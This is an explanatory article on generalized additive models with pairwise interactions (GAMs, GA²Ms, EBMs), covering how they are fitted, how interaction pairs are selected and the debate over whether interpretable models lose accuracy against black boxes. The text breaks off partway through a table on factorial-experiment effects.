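# Can low-order interaction models match black-box accuracy and stay interpretable?

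## What is a low-order interaction model, and why is it called interpretable?

A low-order interaction model predicts a quantity by adding up small functions, each of which depends on only one or two columns of a data table. It might predict the price of a house as a base price, plus an amount read off a curve for floor area, plus an amount read off a curve for year of construction, plus a correction read off a surface for the two together. The prediction uses nothing else, and each curve or surface can be drawn, so a person can in principle look at the whole model. This is why statisticians and computer scientists call such models interpretable. The best-known alternatives, such as random forests and neural networks, can't be inspected this way. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether choosing an interpretable model means accepting worse predictions.

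### Prediction from a table

Each row of the table describes one case, such as a patient. Each column, or attribute, records one fact about the case, such as age. Another column holds the target, which is the value to predict. A learning algorithm takes rows with known targets and produces a function that predicts the target from the attributes.

The usual measure of that function is its test error, which is how far off its predictions are on rows the algorithm never saw. Error on the training rows is a poor guide because a flexible function can memorise them. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with data simulated from a known curved formula. A straight-line model did badly on both training and test rows because it could not fit the curve. A random forest did very well on the training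 rows but much worse on the test rows.

A decision tree makes a prediction from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about the attributes. A random forest builds many such trees with some randomness and combines their predictions by voting or averaging. Boosting adds small trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors that remain after summing the earlier ones. A neural network passes the attributes through layers of simple nonlinear functions and weighted sums, whose weights are adjusted in training. All of these methods pick up nonlinear effects and combined effects without anyone specifying them in advance, which Molnar and colleagues count among the reasons for the methods' success. They are also black boxes, in the sense that nobody can read a prediction as a short list of separate parts.

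### Sums of curves and surfaces

The generalized additive model, or GAM, which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s, has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

Here y is the target, E[y] is its expected value, x₁ to xₚ are the attributes and β₀ is a constant. Each f is a shape function, a curve that the algorithm learns from the data. The link function g sets the scale on which the contributions add up. For a house price, g can leave the value unchanged. For a yes-or-no target, g is usually the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), which lets the sum take any value while the probability p stays between 0 and 1. Linear and logistic regression are the special cases in which every curve is a straight line.

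A GAM has no means of representing a joint effect of two attributes. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, blamed this for the gap in accuracy between GAMs and unrestricted models, and proposed adding surfaces for some of the pairs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ).

Lou and colleagues called the result a GA²M. They argued that it stays readable because a function of two attributes can be drawn as a heat map, with colour showing the function's value. A table with 46 attributes has 1,035 pairs, so they kept only a small selection. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (2025) instead defines a GA²M as containing every pair. The usual reference model of this kind today is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a GA²M built by boosting small trees.

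A term's interaction order is the number of attributes it depends on jointly. A GAM only has terms of order one, and a GA²M has terms up to order two. Black-box models don't have this limit. For example, a tree that splits on five different attributes on the way to a prediction can produce an interaction of order five.

### What counts as an interaction

Two attributes interact in a function when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. If they do not interact, the function can be written as a sum of two parts, each leaving out one of the attributes. Attributes can appear in the same term of a formula without interacting. In an example from Lou and colleagues, log(x₁²x₃) + x₂x₃, the attributes x₁ and x₃ do not interact because log(x₁²x₃) equals 2 log(x₁) + log(x₃). Only x₂ and x₃ interact. Whether attributes interact also depends on the link function. For positive inputs,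 a product of two attributes is an interaction on the ordinary scale but not on a logarithmic one.

The same function can also be split into terms in different ways. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out that adding any constant to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged. The surface for a pair of attributes can likewise absorb the two attributes' individual curves. Without a rule for dividing the function among its terms, a plot of a single term means very little.

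The functional ANOVA (from "analysis of variance") writes a function as a constant plus one term for each attribute, each pair of attributes, each triple and so on. Every term must average to zero over any one of its own attributes. Ten attributes give 1,024 terms, including 45 for pairs and 120 for triples. A theorem in *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) guarantees that exactly one such decomposition exists for a given input distribution.

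A small example shows how it works. Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with the two inputs independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

The constant is the average of f, which is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Averaging f over x₂ with x₁ held fixed gives x₁/2, and subtracting the constant gives the term for x₁, which is x₁/2 − 1/4 = (x₁ − 1/2)/2. By symmetry, the term for x₂ is (x₂ − 1/2)/2. Subtracting the constant and both single-variable terms from f leaves the term for the pair, which is (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2).

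| Term | Formula | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ alone | (x₁ − 1/2)/2 | 3/144 | 3/7 |
| x₂ alone | (x₂ − 1/2)/2 | 3/144 | 3/7 |
| Pair | (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2) | 1/144 | 1/7 |

So a pure product is mostly additive, even though it looks like nothing but interaction. Two straight lines account for six sevenths of its variance. A GAM fitted to this function would have a root-mean-square error of 1/12, compared with the function's standard deviation of about 0.22. The error is largest at the corners. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the constant and the two lines add up to 3/4, and the pair term supplies the remaining 1/4.

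Those shares, called sensitivity indices, depend on both the function and the input distribution. If the inputs run from −1 to 1 instead, both single terms of the same formula vanish and the pair term carries all the variance. SLDS LMU's lecture slides for *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a course at LMU Munich, derive the zero averages for independent inputs and use them to show that the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the total. When attributes are correlated, as they are in most real tables, the variance is harder to divide among the terms.

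A GAM can be seen as a functional ANOVA that keeps only the single-variable terms, and a GA²M as one that also keeps some of the pairwise terms. How much accuracy either model loses depends on how much of the true relationship lies in the terms it omits.

### Reading and repairing a model

The standard example of what a reader can do with such a model comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor.) But a set of readable rules learned from the same kind of data included the surprising finding that patients with asthma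 had a *lower* risk of dying.

The pattern was real, because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they survived more often than other patients. But using the rule to decide admissions would have sent some of the most endangered patients home. The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, but they set the neural networks aside because they did not know how many other patterns like it the networks had learned.

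*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) returned to one of these data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 attributes, and fitted a GA²M with 56 terms, a curve for each attribute and a surface for each of ten pairs. The asthma effect appeared again, this time in its own plot. The paper describes repairing the model by deleting the term or by having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. It suggests that the same confusion may explain why chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients.

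Other plots revealed problems in the data. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and the table contained no heart rates in that range. Someone had entered zero for the 91 percent of patients whose rate was normal or unmeasured.

A reader can follow a single prediction using only addition. The age curve contributes about −0.25 for patients under 50 and about 0.35 for those 85 and over. If we read the scores as log-odds, that difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8, whatever the other single-attribute curves contribute, though any surface that involves age adjusts this figure. A doctor could sort a patient's 56 contributions by size to see which ones affected the result most.

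On the 4,352 test patients, the GA²M had an AUC of 0.858, the plain GAM 0.854, boosted trees 0.849, a random forest 0.846 and logistic regression 0.843. The GA²M scored highest, but this is one data set, the whole spread is under 0.02, and the winning method was the authors' own. The repairs are the more interesting result, but an expert can only correct a curve that looks wrong to somebody, and the asthma error was easy for anyone with medical training to spot.

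A GA²M is intrinsically interpretable, which means that its own structure shows how it makes predictions. The alternative is post hoc explanation, in which an analyst trains a black box and then applies a second method to describe it. For instance, a partial dependence plot traces the average prediction of any model as one attribute varies, and Shapley values divide a single prediction among the attributes. Molnar and colleagues note that such tools let an analyst keep the accuracy of the black box while learning something about it, but they also list ways the tools mislead. Many feed altered rows to the model, and when attributes depend on one another, those rows can describe cases that never occur.

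Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is the most prominent critic of the post hoc approach. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box everywhere could replace it. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal record, since the linear model could match the scores closely while using different attributes.

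This is a good argument, but only about fidelity to the model. The asthma curve represented the GA²M exactly and was still wrong about asthma. The GA²M computed its predictions from the plotted curves, so an editor could change the predictions by changing a curve, which is not possible with a partial dependence plot of a forest.

### Must accuracy be paid for with opacity?

The classic statement that readable models predict badly comes from Breiman (2001), the inventor of the random forest. In *Statistical Modeling*, he compared forests with single decision trees on ten data sets, and the forests had the lower test error on every one. In recognising printed letters, the error fell from 12.4 to 3.4 percent. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma and advised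 going for accuracy first and trying to understand the result later.

Rudin calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful attributes. She argues that on such data, after sensible preparation, boosted trees, forests and neural networks often do no better than much simpler models. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed data set. Larger gains came from interpreting the models, finding faults in the data and starting again. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that told entrants to build a black box and explain it, but an additive model did as well as the black boxes and won a prize. Rudin also compares COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending that uses about 130 inputs, with three if-then rules about age, sex and past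 offences. The two had similar error rates on data from one Florida county.

These cases come from the practice of Rudin, a committed advocate of interpretable models, who acknowledges that her field reports results selectively. Her theoretical argument does not depend on these cases. Breiman had observed that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect. Rudin draws on this observation to argue, against Breiman, that if the set of good models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one.

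The argument gives a reason to expect a simple, accurate model in many cases, but Rudin concedes that it may be hard to find, and nothing guarantees that it will be a sum of curves and surfaces. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, also limits the claim to noisy problems, where two identical rows can have different outcomes. She grants that complex networks do better on problems that are not noisy, such as recognising a chair in a photograph. Breiman's own figures fit this fairly well. On a diabetes data set, where one would expect plenty of noise, the forest reduced the tree's error only from 25.3 to 24.2 percent. On the breast-cancer data, however, it halved the error.

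Breiman and Rudin disagree partly over what counts as a "simple" model. Breiman's simple models were linear regressions and single trees grown by the methods of 1984. Rudin counts GAMs as simple, and a GAM can fit patterns that a straight line can't, such as a risk of reoffending that falls with age and then levels off. In 2001 Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring firm Fair Isaac, commenting on Breiman's paper, told him that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman thought this was an exception. Finding out whether he was right requires test errors for well-tuned models of both kinds on many tabular datasets, because anecdotes and theory can't settle the question. It also requires a judgment about how large a difference in accuracy matters, since Molnar and colleagues would accept a complex model only where its advantage is both statistically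 significant and large enough to matter.

Advocates of these models have less evidence that people can read them than that they are accurate. Rudin describes her simple models as small enough for an index card or a sheet of paper, and cites the finding that people can handle about seven items at once. The pneumonia model, by contrast, had 56 plots. Zhang and colleagues urge caution in calling additive models interpretable, because different sets of curves can give almost the same predictions. In their extreme case, two columns of the table are identical, so a GAM can assign the entire effect to either one. Which column seems to matter in the plots then depends on where the model put the effect.

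## How are these models fitted, and how are the pairs chosen?

Two programs can fit the same kind of additive model to the same data and produce different plots, because they adjust the curves by different amounts at each step, favour different curve shapes or choose different pairs of attributes.

Several methods fit good curves to single attributes. Choosing which pairs should get a surface is harder, mostly because a table with many attributes has so many pairs.

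### Smoothing and backfitting

With one attribute, a GAM is a curve through a scatter of points. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, fitted this curve with a simple smoother. To find the curve's height at 80 square metres, for example, the smoother fits a straight line to the prices of the houses closest to that size and takes the line's value at 80. They call the share of rows used in each of these fits the span. A very small span makes the curve pass through every point, including the noise, while a span that covers the whole table gives an ordinary regression line. They chose a span in between by cross-validation, predicting each row from a curve fitted without it and keeping the span with the smallest squared error.

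With several attributes, the curves have to share the target between them. Backfitting does this one curve at a time:

1. Set the constant to the average of the target and every curve to zero.
2. For the first attribute, subtract the constant and all the *other* curves from the target. Smooth what is left against the first attribute, and shift the result so that it averages zero. This is the attribute's new curve.
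3. Do the same for each of the other attributes, then go round again until the curves stop changing.

For a yes-or-no target, Hastie and Tibshirani run this loop inside an outer loop that repeatedly recalculates an adjusted target on the scale of the link function.

Modern spline software uses a penalty instead of a span. Wood (2020), in *Inference and computation with generalized additive models and their extensions*, describes the approach behind mgcv, Wood's widely used package for the statistical language R. For a numerical target with normally distributed noise, it amounts to choosing the curve f that minimises

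Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ ∫ f″(x)² dx.

The first part measures how badly the curve fits. The second derivative f″ measures how sharply the curve bends, so the integral is zero for any straight line and large for a wiggly curve. λ controls how heavily bending is penalized. In one of Wood's illustrations, three curves through the same 100 points have integrals of 377,000, 110,000 and 2,500, and only the last looks like one a person would draw.

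The software builds each curve as a weighted sum of fixed, bump-shaped functions, and fitting means finding the weights. Potts and Schmischke use cosines instead of bumps. The software can choose the smoothing parameter λ by cross-validation, or it can treat smooth curves as more probable in advance and pick the λ that makes the data most probable overall. Wood applied the second method to global temperatures since 1850, using 50 bump-shaped functions, and got a curve about as flexible as one with 11.7 ordinary parameters.

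### Boosting one attribute at a time

An EBM builds each curve as a step function by adding up many small trees. *InterpretML* (2019) introduced EBMs as a fast implementation of the GA²M, along with a software package also called InterpretML. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (Nori, Caruana and colleagues, 2021) gives the full training loop. The algorithm first sorts the values of each numerical attribute into bins with roughly equal numbers of rows. Then, for each attribute in turn, it grows a small tree that can split only on that attribute, multiplies the tree's predictions by a small learning rate, adds them to the attribute's curve and recalculates the residuals (the remaining errors). Because each tree uses only one attribute, the sum can't contain an interaction.

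We can work through one round by hand with six invented houses. The model starts by predicting their average price, 240 thousand, for every house.

| House | Floor area | Built | Price | Residual at start | After area step | After age step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | small | old | 150 | −90 | −86 | −83 |
| B | small | new | 190 | −50 | −46 | −49 |
| C | medium | old | 200 | −40 | −36 | −33 |
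| D | medium | new | 260 | +20 | +24 | +21 |
| E | large | old | 280 | +40 | +32 | +35 |
| F | large | new | 360 | +120 | +112 | +109 |

The tree for floor area is limited to one cut, so it has two options. A cut between medium and large leaves four houses with an average residual of −40 on one side and two with an average of +80 on the other. Predicting those averages would remove 19,200 of the 28,600 in total squared error. A cut between small and medium would remove only 14,700, so the algorithm cuts between medium and large. With a learning rate of 0.1, the floor-area curve moves by −4 for small and medium houses and by +8 for large ones. The algorithm then fits the age tree to the updated residuals, which average −30 for old houses and +30 for new ones, so the age curve moves by −3 and +3.

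This round reduces the RMSE from about 69 to 63. If the rounds continue until the error stops falling, the floor-area curve settles at −70, −10 and +80, and the age curve at −30 and +30. The software can then discard the trees, since each curve is a list with one number per bin. According to InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, EBMs are slow to train but predict very quickly, because each prediction only requires looking up one number per term and adding them.

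The small steps matter when attributes overlap. Suppose two columns are identical. If each tree made its full correction, the model would assign the whole effect to the first column and none to the second. With a learning rate of η, the first column gets a share η of the effect, the second gets η of what remains, and so on in alternation. The first column ends up with 1/(2 − η) of the effect. At InterpretML's default rate of 0.04 for regression, that is 51 percent, so the order of the columns hardly matters. However, neither column's plot shows the full effect.

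InterpretML's *Hyperparameters* lists the other current defaults, which include up to 1,024 bins per attribute, trees with two leaves and up to 50,000 rounds. The software fits 14 versions of the model, called outer bags, each time holding back a different 15 percent of the rows and stopping when the error on those rows no longer improves. It averages the 14 curves and uses their spread to draw the error bars on the plots.

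EBM software no longer follows a strict round-robin scheme, although most descriptions, including InterpretML's own, mention only that method. In GitHub's *Some hyperparameter questions*, a maintainer says that pure cycling tended to overfit some attributes and underfit others, and that late overfitting seems to have caused some of the jagged edges in EBM plots. The newer version spends most of its steps on whichever attribute has the largest estimated reduction in error, and by default it cycles through all attributes only to update those estimates. InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* says the change dates from February 2024 and may alter the curves, so an analyst who upgrades the package may get a different explanation of the same data.

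The same release turned on smoothing. For the first 500 rounds in regression, or 75 in classification, the trees cut at random places instead of the best ones. Many small steps in random places add up to something close to a slope, and later rounds can still add sharp jumps where they fit the data. Nori and colleagues had already found that random cuts reduced accuracy only slightly. In InterpretML's *Smoothing EBMs*, the developers fitted a model to data simulated from known formulas, including a cosine and a square wave, and judged from the plots that it had recovered them. They had 50,000 rows and set the number of pairs to three, the true number.

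### Networks as shape functions

A neural additive model uses a small neural network for each curve. Each network takes in one attribute and outputs one number, and the model adds up these numbers. Training adjusts the weights of all the networks together. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues, 2026) uses networks with 6,721 weights each, enough to produce a very irregular curve. Training therefore includes restraints, such as penalizing large outputs and randomly switching off whole attributes.

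A neural basis model cuts the number of weights by sharing. A single larger network turns one input value into 100 numbers, h₁(x) to h₁₀₀(x), and every attribute's curve is its own weighted sum of these:

fⱼ(x) = aⱼ₁h₁(x) + aⱼ₂h₂(x) + … + aⱼ₁₀₀h₁₀₀(x).

At the network size that Kishimoto and colleagues use, a model with 500 attributes needs about 3.4 million weights with separate networks and about 114,000 with a shared one. Sharing doesn't reduce computing time, though, because the shared network still has to run once for every attribute.

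### Steps or smooth curves

Each method favours certain shapes, and a reader of the plots needs to know which. Trees produce flat stretches with jumps between them. This suits real thresholds and oddities in the data, such as the zeros that stood for normal heart rates in the pneumonia table, which a spline would tend to blend into neighbouring values. But when the true effect is gradual, trees still produce small jumps that a reader can easily mistake for thresholds. With splines, the penalty rounds off real jumps. Networks with the usual units produce an unbroken line of short straight pieces, which may bend gently or turn almost vertical depending on the weights, so it is harder to say in advance which shapes they will favour.

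Transport researchers, for example, need a curve's slope to tell them how much each extra minute of travel puts people off, but a staircase curve has a slope of zero almost everywhere. *ParamBoost* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026) therefore boosts trees whose leaves add linear, quadratic or cubic pieces as well as constants. The curve has no breaks if every piece starts from zero at its cut, and further restrictions on the cuts make the slope and curvature continuous too. The user can also force a curve to keep rising or falling, or to bend in only one direction.

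Salvadé and Hillel compared ParamBoost with six other additive models on 11 data sets. None of the models had pair terms. One of the six, APLR, boosts straight-line segments. The table gives the mean squared error (the RMSE squared) on test rows from four of the data sets.

| Model | Concrete strength | Power plant output | Heating load | Protein structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 112.9 | 21.0 | 9.10 | 27.2 |
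| Splines (mgcv) | 113.0 | 21.0 | 9.00 | 27.2 |
| Neural additive model | 52.2 | 20.8 | 8.56 | 24.2 |
| Neural basis model | 48.2 | 19.3 | 10.66 | 30.9 |
| APLR | 34.0 | 17.8 | 1.11 | 24.7 |
| EBM | 28.2 | 13.4 | 1.23 | 23.5 |
| ParamBoost | 27.8 | 15.9 | 1.22 | 23.6 |

Of the 11 data sets, ParamBoost had a lower error than EBM on six, a higher error on four, and the same error on one. Most of the gaps are tiny. On Boston house prices the scores were 13.683 and 13.691, while each model's results varied by more than 4 between random splits. The clearest exception is the power plant data, where EBM did better. ParamBoost ran on its default settings while the other models were tuned, which counts in ParamBoost's favour. However, Salvadé and Hillel entered the version with no continuity requirement, so the benchmark provides little evidence about smooth curves. They measured the effect of smoothness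 separately, on data about how Londoners choose to travel. The loss rose from 0.6734 to 0.6749 with smooth curves and to 0.6757 with all the constraints, which is a small increase in exchange for plots with meaningful slopes.

The spline results look wrong. The splines, fitted with mgcv, did no better than linear regression on any of the four data sets, even though splines can bend and every other kind of curve at least halved linear regression's error on the concrete data. The chosen settings most likely flattened the splines, so these results are not evidence against them.

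Results for the networks also depend on who runs them. Salvadé and Hillel and Kishimoto and colleagues both used a data set on recognising people's activities from phone sensors. The neural additive model had twice the loss of EBM in Salvadé and Hillel's comparison, but was slightly more accurate than EBM in Kishimoto and colleagues', at 98.5 percent against 98.35. Both results can be right, because loss also depends on how confident the predictions are. Kishimoto and colleagues found that the neural additive model did better than an EBM without pairs on five of six data sets, all with more than 500 attributes. On three of the six, plain logistic regression beat every model made only of curves.

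### Scoring the pairs

Ten attributes give 45 pairs, but 40 attributes give 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. Carefully fitting a surface to every pair to find out which ones help would take a long time, and 780 heat maps are more than a person could reasonably read.

Lou and colleagues rank the pairs with a fast scoring procedure called FAST. It starts from the residuals of the finished curves, so anything that single attributes can explain is already removed. For each pair, it cuts each attribute once, which divides the rows into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. It tries every combination of cuts and keeps the one with the smallest remaining squared error. The pairs with the lowest remaining error rank highest.

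The six houses illustrate what FAST detects. The finished curves leave residuals of +10, −10, 0, 0, −10 and +10 for houses A to F. Being new adds less to the price of a small house than the curves predict, and more to the price of a large one. Cutting between small and medium and between old and new gives quadrant averages of +10, −10, −5 and +5, and reduces the squared error from 400 to 100. A cut on floor area or age alone would not reduce the error, because the residuals average zero for each size and each age.

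FAST needs little computation because it reads the data only once per pair. It stores the totals for each cell of a small grid, with eight bins per attribute in the experiments of Lou and colleagues, and uses running sums to compute any set of quadrant averages. On data simulated from a formula with ten attributes and 11 interacting pairs, FAST ranked ten of the true pairs highest but placed a false pair above the eleventh. Ranking took less than a second, compared with almost a week for the method that Lou and colleagues considered probably the most accurate available.

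In the second stage of fitting, the algorithm freezes the curves and uses boosting to fit surfaces for the top-ranked pairs to the residuals. Ordinary trees work poorly here because they choose their first cut by how much it helps on its own, and once the curves are fitted, no single cut helps. Lou and colleagues instead try every first cut on one attribute, find the best cut on the other attribute for each side, and keep the best combination.

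The ranking gets worse when there are many attributes and few rows, which is when an analyst needs it most. In simulations with 100 attributes (4,950 pairs), FAST needed about a million rows to reach an average precision of 0.7, where 1 means that every true pair ranks above every false one. Correlated attributes also cause false positives. When Lou and colleagues made an irrelevant attribute closely correlated with a relevant one, FAST proposed a pair containing the irrelevant one. The surface for that pair shrank as boosting went on, so it did little harm to the predictions. The test is also less sensitive to patterns that switch back and forth several times, because they partly cancel out within large quadrants.

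Even so, ranking the pairs gives better accuracy than choosing them at random. On a physics data set, adding 1,000 random pairs to a GAM left its error rate at 28.8 percent, while adding the top 1,000 pairs from FAST lowered it to 28.2 percent. The improvement was larger on telecommunications data, where the RMSE fell from 21.6 to 10.6 with FAST, but this is weaker evidence for the ranking because random pairs also lowered the RMSE to 11.4. That data set has fewer than 1,200 pairs, so a random 1,000 include most of them.

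Someone still has to decide how many pairs to keep. The pneumonia model had ten for its 46 attributes. InterpretML's default is now three times the number of attributes for classification, which would give the pneumonia model 138 pairs, and five times for regression. According to InterpretML, accuracy in regression tends to be best at 25 to 50 times the number of attributes, but this would usually be too many pairs to interpret. With 40 attributes, 25 times is 1,000, which is more than the 780 possible pairs. Even within this family of models, there is a trade-off between accuracy and readability, and the default settings already favour accuracy.

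Neural models can choose their terms during training. Kishimoto and colleagues fix the number of curves and surfaces in advance and give every input to them adjustable weights over all the attributes. Each input starts as a blend of attributes, and over 4,000 training steps the weights shift until only one attribute remains. With 500 attributes, their model has 7.5 million weights, compared with 850 million for a model with a network for every pair. With 500 curves and 500 surfaces, the better of their two versions beat an EBM with pairs on all three data sets where they tested both models, for example by 80.1 to 78.3 percent on one with 4,296 attributes. They say the advantage fades below about 100 attributes.

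### Taking the interactions from a larger model

A tabular foundation model is a large network trained on many tables that can predict on a new table without further training. These models are black boxes, but they seem to be good at detecting interactions. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, use one to choose the terms for an EBM. Their method, TabDistill, first gives the table to a foundation model called TabPFN. For each row, a second program hides different sets of attributes, records how the prediction changes and finds a short formula that reproduces the changes. The formula shows which attributes matter jointly for that row. TabDistill counts how often each combination appears across the rows and passes the most frequent ones to the EBM. The EBM then learns its own curves and surfaces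 from the data and makes the final predictions without TabPFN.

Jia and colleagues ranked nine ways of choosing interactions on 35 regression and 44 classification data sets, allowing the EBM between one and eight interactions. In regression, TabDistill had an average rank of 3.52 by absolute error and FAST 4.64, where 1 is best. TabDistill's lead was largest with one interaction (1.82 against 3.56) and shrank with eight (4.23 against 4.91). TabDistill was also ahead on most classification measures, though FAST did better on AUC with five or six interactions.

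TabDistill's choices were also more stable. When Jia and colleagues gave each method 400 samples instead of 500, TabDistill still picked 75 percent of the same eight interactions, and FAST picked 60 percent. FAST's figure is worrying for anyone who wants to read the surfaces as facts about the world, because a modest change in the data replaced about three of the eight interactions.

These results are promising, but they don't show that a foundation model is better at finding *pairs*. Unlike FAST, TabDistill could also choose triples, so some of its advantage may come from a richer set of terms. Average ranks also don't show how large the improvement is, and seven of the nine methods were variants of TabDistill. All the data sets had fewer than ten attributes and fewer than 2,000 rows, so none had more than 36 pairs to choose from. Running the method on large tables takes a lot of computation,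 and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that it can pass on the foundation model's mistakes.

TabDistill found a useful triple in 1,538 advertisements for used Fiat 500s. It picked out longitude, latitude and model type, because the prices of sport models vary with location differently from those of other models. No surface for two attributes can represent that difference, and a reader would need a separate map for each model type to see it.

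## How much accuracy is lost by leaving out higher-order interactions?

The accuracy lost by leaving out a term like the Fiat 500 triple depends on how much of the target's variance the term accounts for, how noisy the target is and how many rows the model has to learn from. If the attributes are independent, a short calculation gives the smallest error any pair model can reach.

### The smallest possible error

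Let f be the true function. Its functional ANOVA splits it into A, which collects the constant, the single-attribute terms and the pair terms, and R, which collects all the terms of order three and above. Let g be any model with terms up to order two. Its error is

f − g = (A − g) + R.

Each term in R depends on at least three attributes, so a function of two attributes leaves out at least one of them. Averaging over that attribute turns the term in R into zero, so the product of the two functions also averages to zero. If we square the equation and take averages, no cross term remains:

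average of (f − g)² = average of (A − g)² + variance of R.

The error is smallest when g equals A, and it then equals the variance of R. *Additive models in high dimensions*, by Hegland and Pestov, proves the same result for any limit on the order. More data or a better algorithm for fitting g can't reduce the error below this minimum.

The RMSE is the square root of the variance a model misses, so a small share of missed variance corresponds to a larger share of the target's standard deviation. A model that misses 1 percent of the variance has an RMSE of 10 percent of the standard deviation, and one that misses 4 percent has an RMSE of 20 percent.

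The *superposition dimension* of a function is the lowest order at which the terms up to that order account for nearly all the variance, usually 99 percent, as in *High-Dimensional Quasi-Monte Carlo via Combinatorial Discrepancy* (2025). At that threshold, a function with a superposition dimension of two has a pair model with an RMSE of at most a tenth of the function's standard deviation. *Valuation of mortgage-backed securities using Brownian bridges to reduce effective dimension* (Caflisch, Morokoff and Owen) used this kind of measure to explain why a numerical integration method worked well on financial problems with as many as 360 inputs.

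### Products of several attributes

The product of two inputs between 0 and 1 turned out to be mostly additive. The same calculation works for a product of k independent inputs. Each input equals its mean, 1/2, plus a deviation with variance 1/12. Multiplying out the k brackets gives one term for every subset of the inputs, containing the deviations of the inputs in the subset and a factor of 1/2 for each of the others. These are the functional ANOVA terms. A term of order j has variance (1/12)ʲ(1/4)ᵏ⁻ʲ, and there are C(k, j) of them, where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs from k. The terms of order j together hold this share of the variance:

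C(k, j) × 3ᵏ⁻ʲ / (4ᵏ − 3ᵏ).

With three inputs, the shares for orders one, two and three are 27/37, 9/37 and 1/37.

| Inputs | Order one | Order two | Order three and above | RMSE of best pair model, in standard deviations | Superposition dimension (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 73.0% | 24.3% | 2.7% | 0.16 | 3 |
| 4 | 61.7% | 30.9% | 7.4% | 0.27 | 3 |
| 5 | 51.9% | 34.6% | 13.6% | 0.37 | 4 |
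| 6 | 43.3% | 36.1% | 20.6% | 0.45 | 4 |

With six inputs, single-input curves and pairwise surfaces explain about 79 percent of the variance, so the best pairwise model still has a typical error of almost half a standard deviation.

If the inputs run from −1 to 1 instead, the term with all k deviations holds all the variance, as the pair term did for two inputs. Hegland and Pestov note that the best model of any lower order then predicts zero everywhere. With three inputs, raising x₁ raises the product when x₂x₃ is positive and lowers it when x₂x₃ is negative. Knowing x₂ alone isn't enough to tell which will happen, because x₃ is equally likely to be positive or negative. A pair model therefore can't do better than predicting zero, even with more data.

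Which of these cases applies depends on the variance of each factor divided by the square of its mean. This ratio is 1/3 for inputs between 0 and 1 and infinite for centred inputs. It is much smaller in one of Hegland and Pestov's examples, exp(−(x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n) with inputs between −1 and 1, which is a product of n factors that all stay close to 1. With ten inputs, the ratio is about 0.0009, and the terms of order three and above account for roughly a hundred-thousandth of the variance.

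Hegland and Pestov prove a more general result for smooth functions of many attributes that matter about equally. As the number of attributes n grows, and the influence of each one shrinks accordingly, the RMSE of the best pair model falls at least as fast as n^(−3/2). The result suits targets that average over many similar parts, such as a company's employees. It is of little use for a table in which three attributes matter far more than the rest.

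### The sparsity-of-effects hypothesis

Advocates of low-order models often rely on sparsity of effects, the hypothesis that single attributes and low-order interactions govern most real systems. The method in *Interpretable Approximation of High-Dimensional Data* (Potts and Schmischke, 2021) depends on this hypothesis, which Potts and Schmischke describe as something people have theorized. They concede that nobody can assume a low superposition dimension for every problem, so they set a low limit on the order and check the result on test data. *Worst-Case Completion of Tensors with Approximately Few ANOVA Terms* (Foucart and Shao, 2026) states more confidently that the pattern holds in many applications. The examples it cites are weaker evidence about tables of patients or house sales, because they come from areas such as molecular dynamics and mathematical finance, where the function is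 often a formula or a simulation.

Engineering experiments provide a more direct test. In a full factorial experiment, the experimenter sets each factor to one of two levels and tries every combination, and can therefore estimate interactions of every order. *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (Li, 2006) collected 46 such experiments with 113 measured responses and used a statistical threshold to classify each effect as active or inactive.

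| Type of effect | Number of possible effects | Share active |
|---|---|---|
| Single factor | 410 | 41% |
| Two-factor interaction | 569 | 11% |
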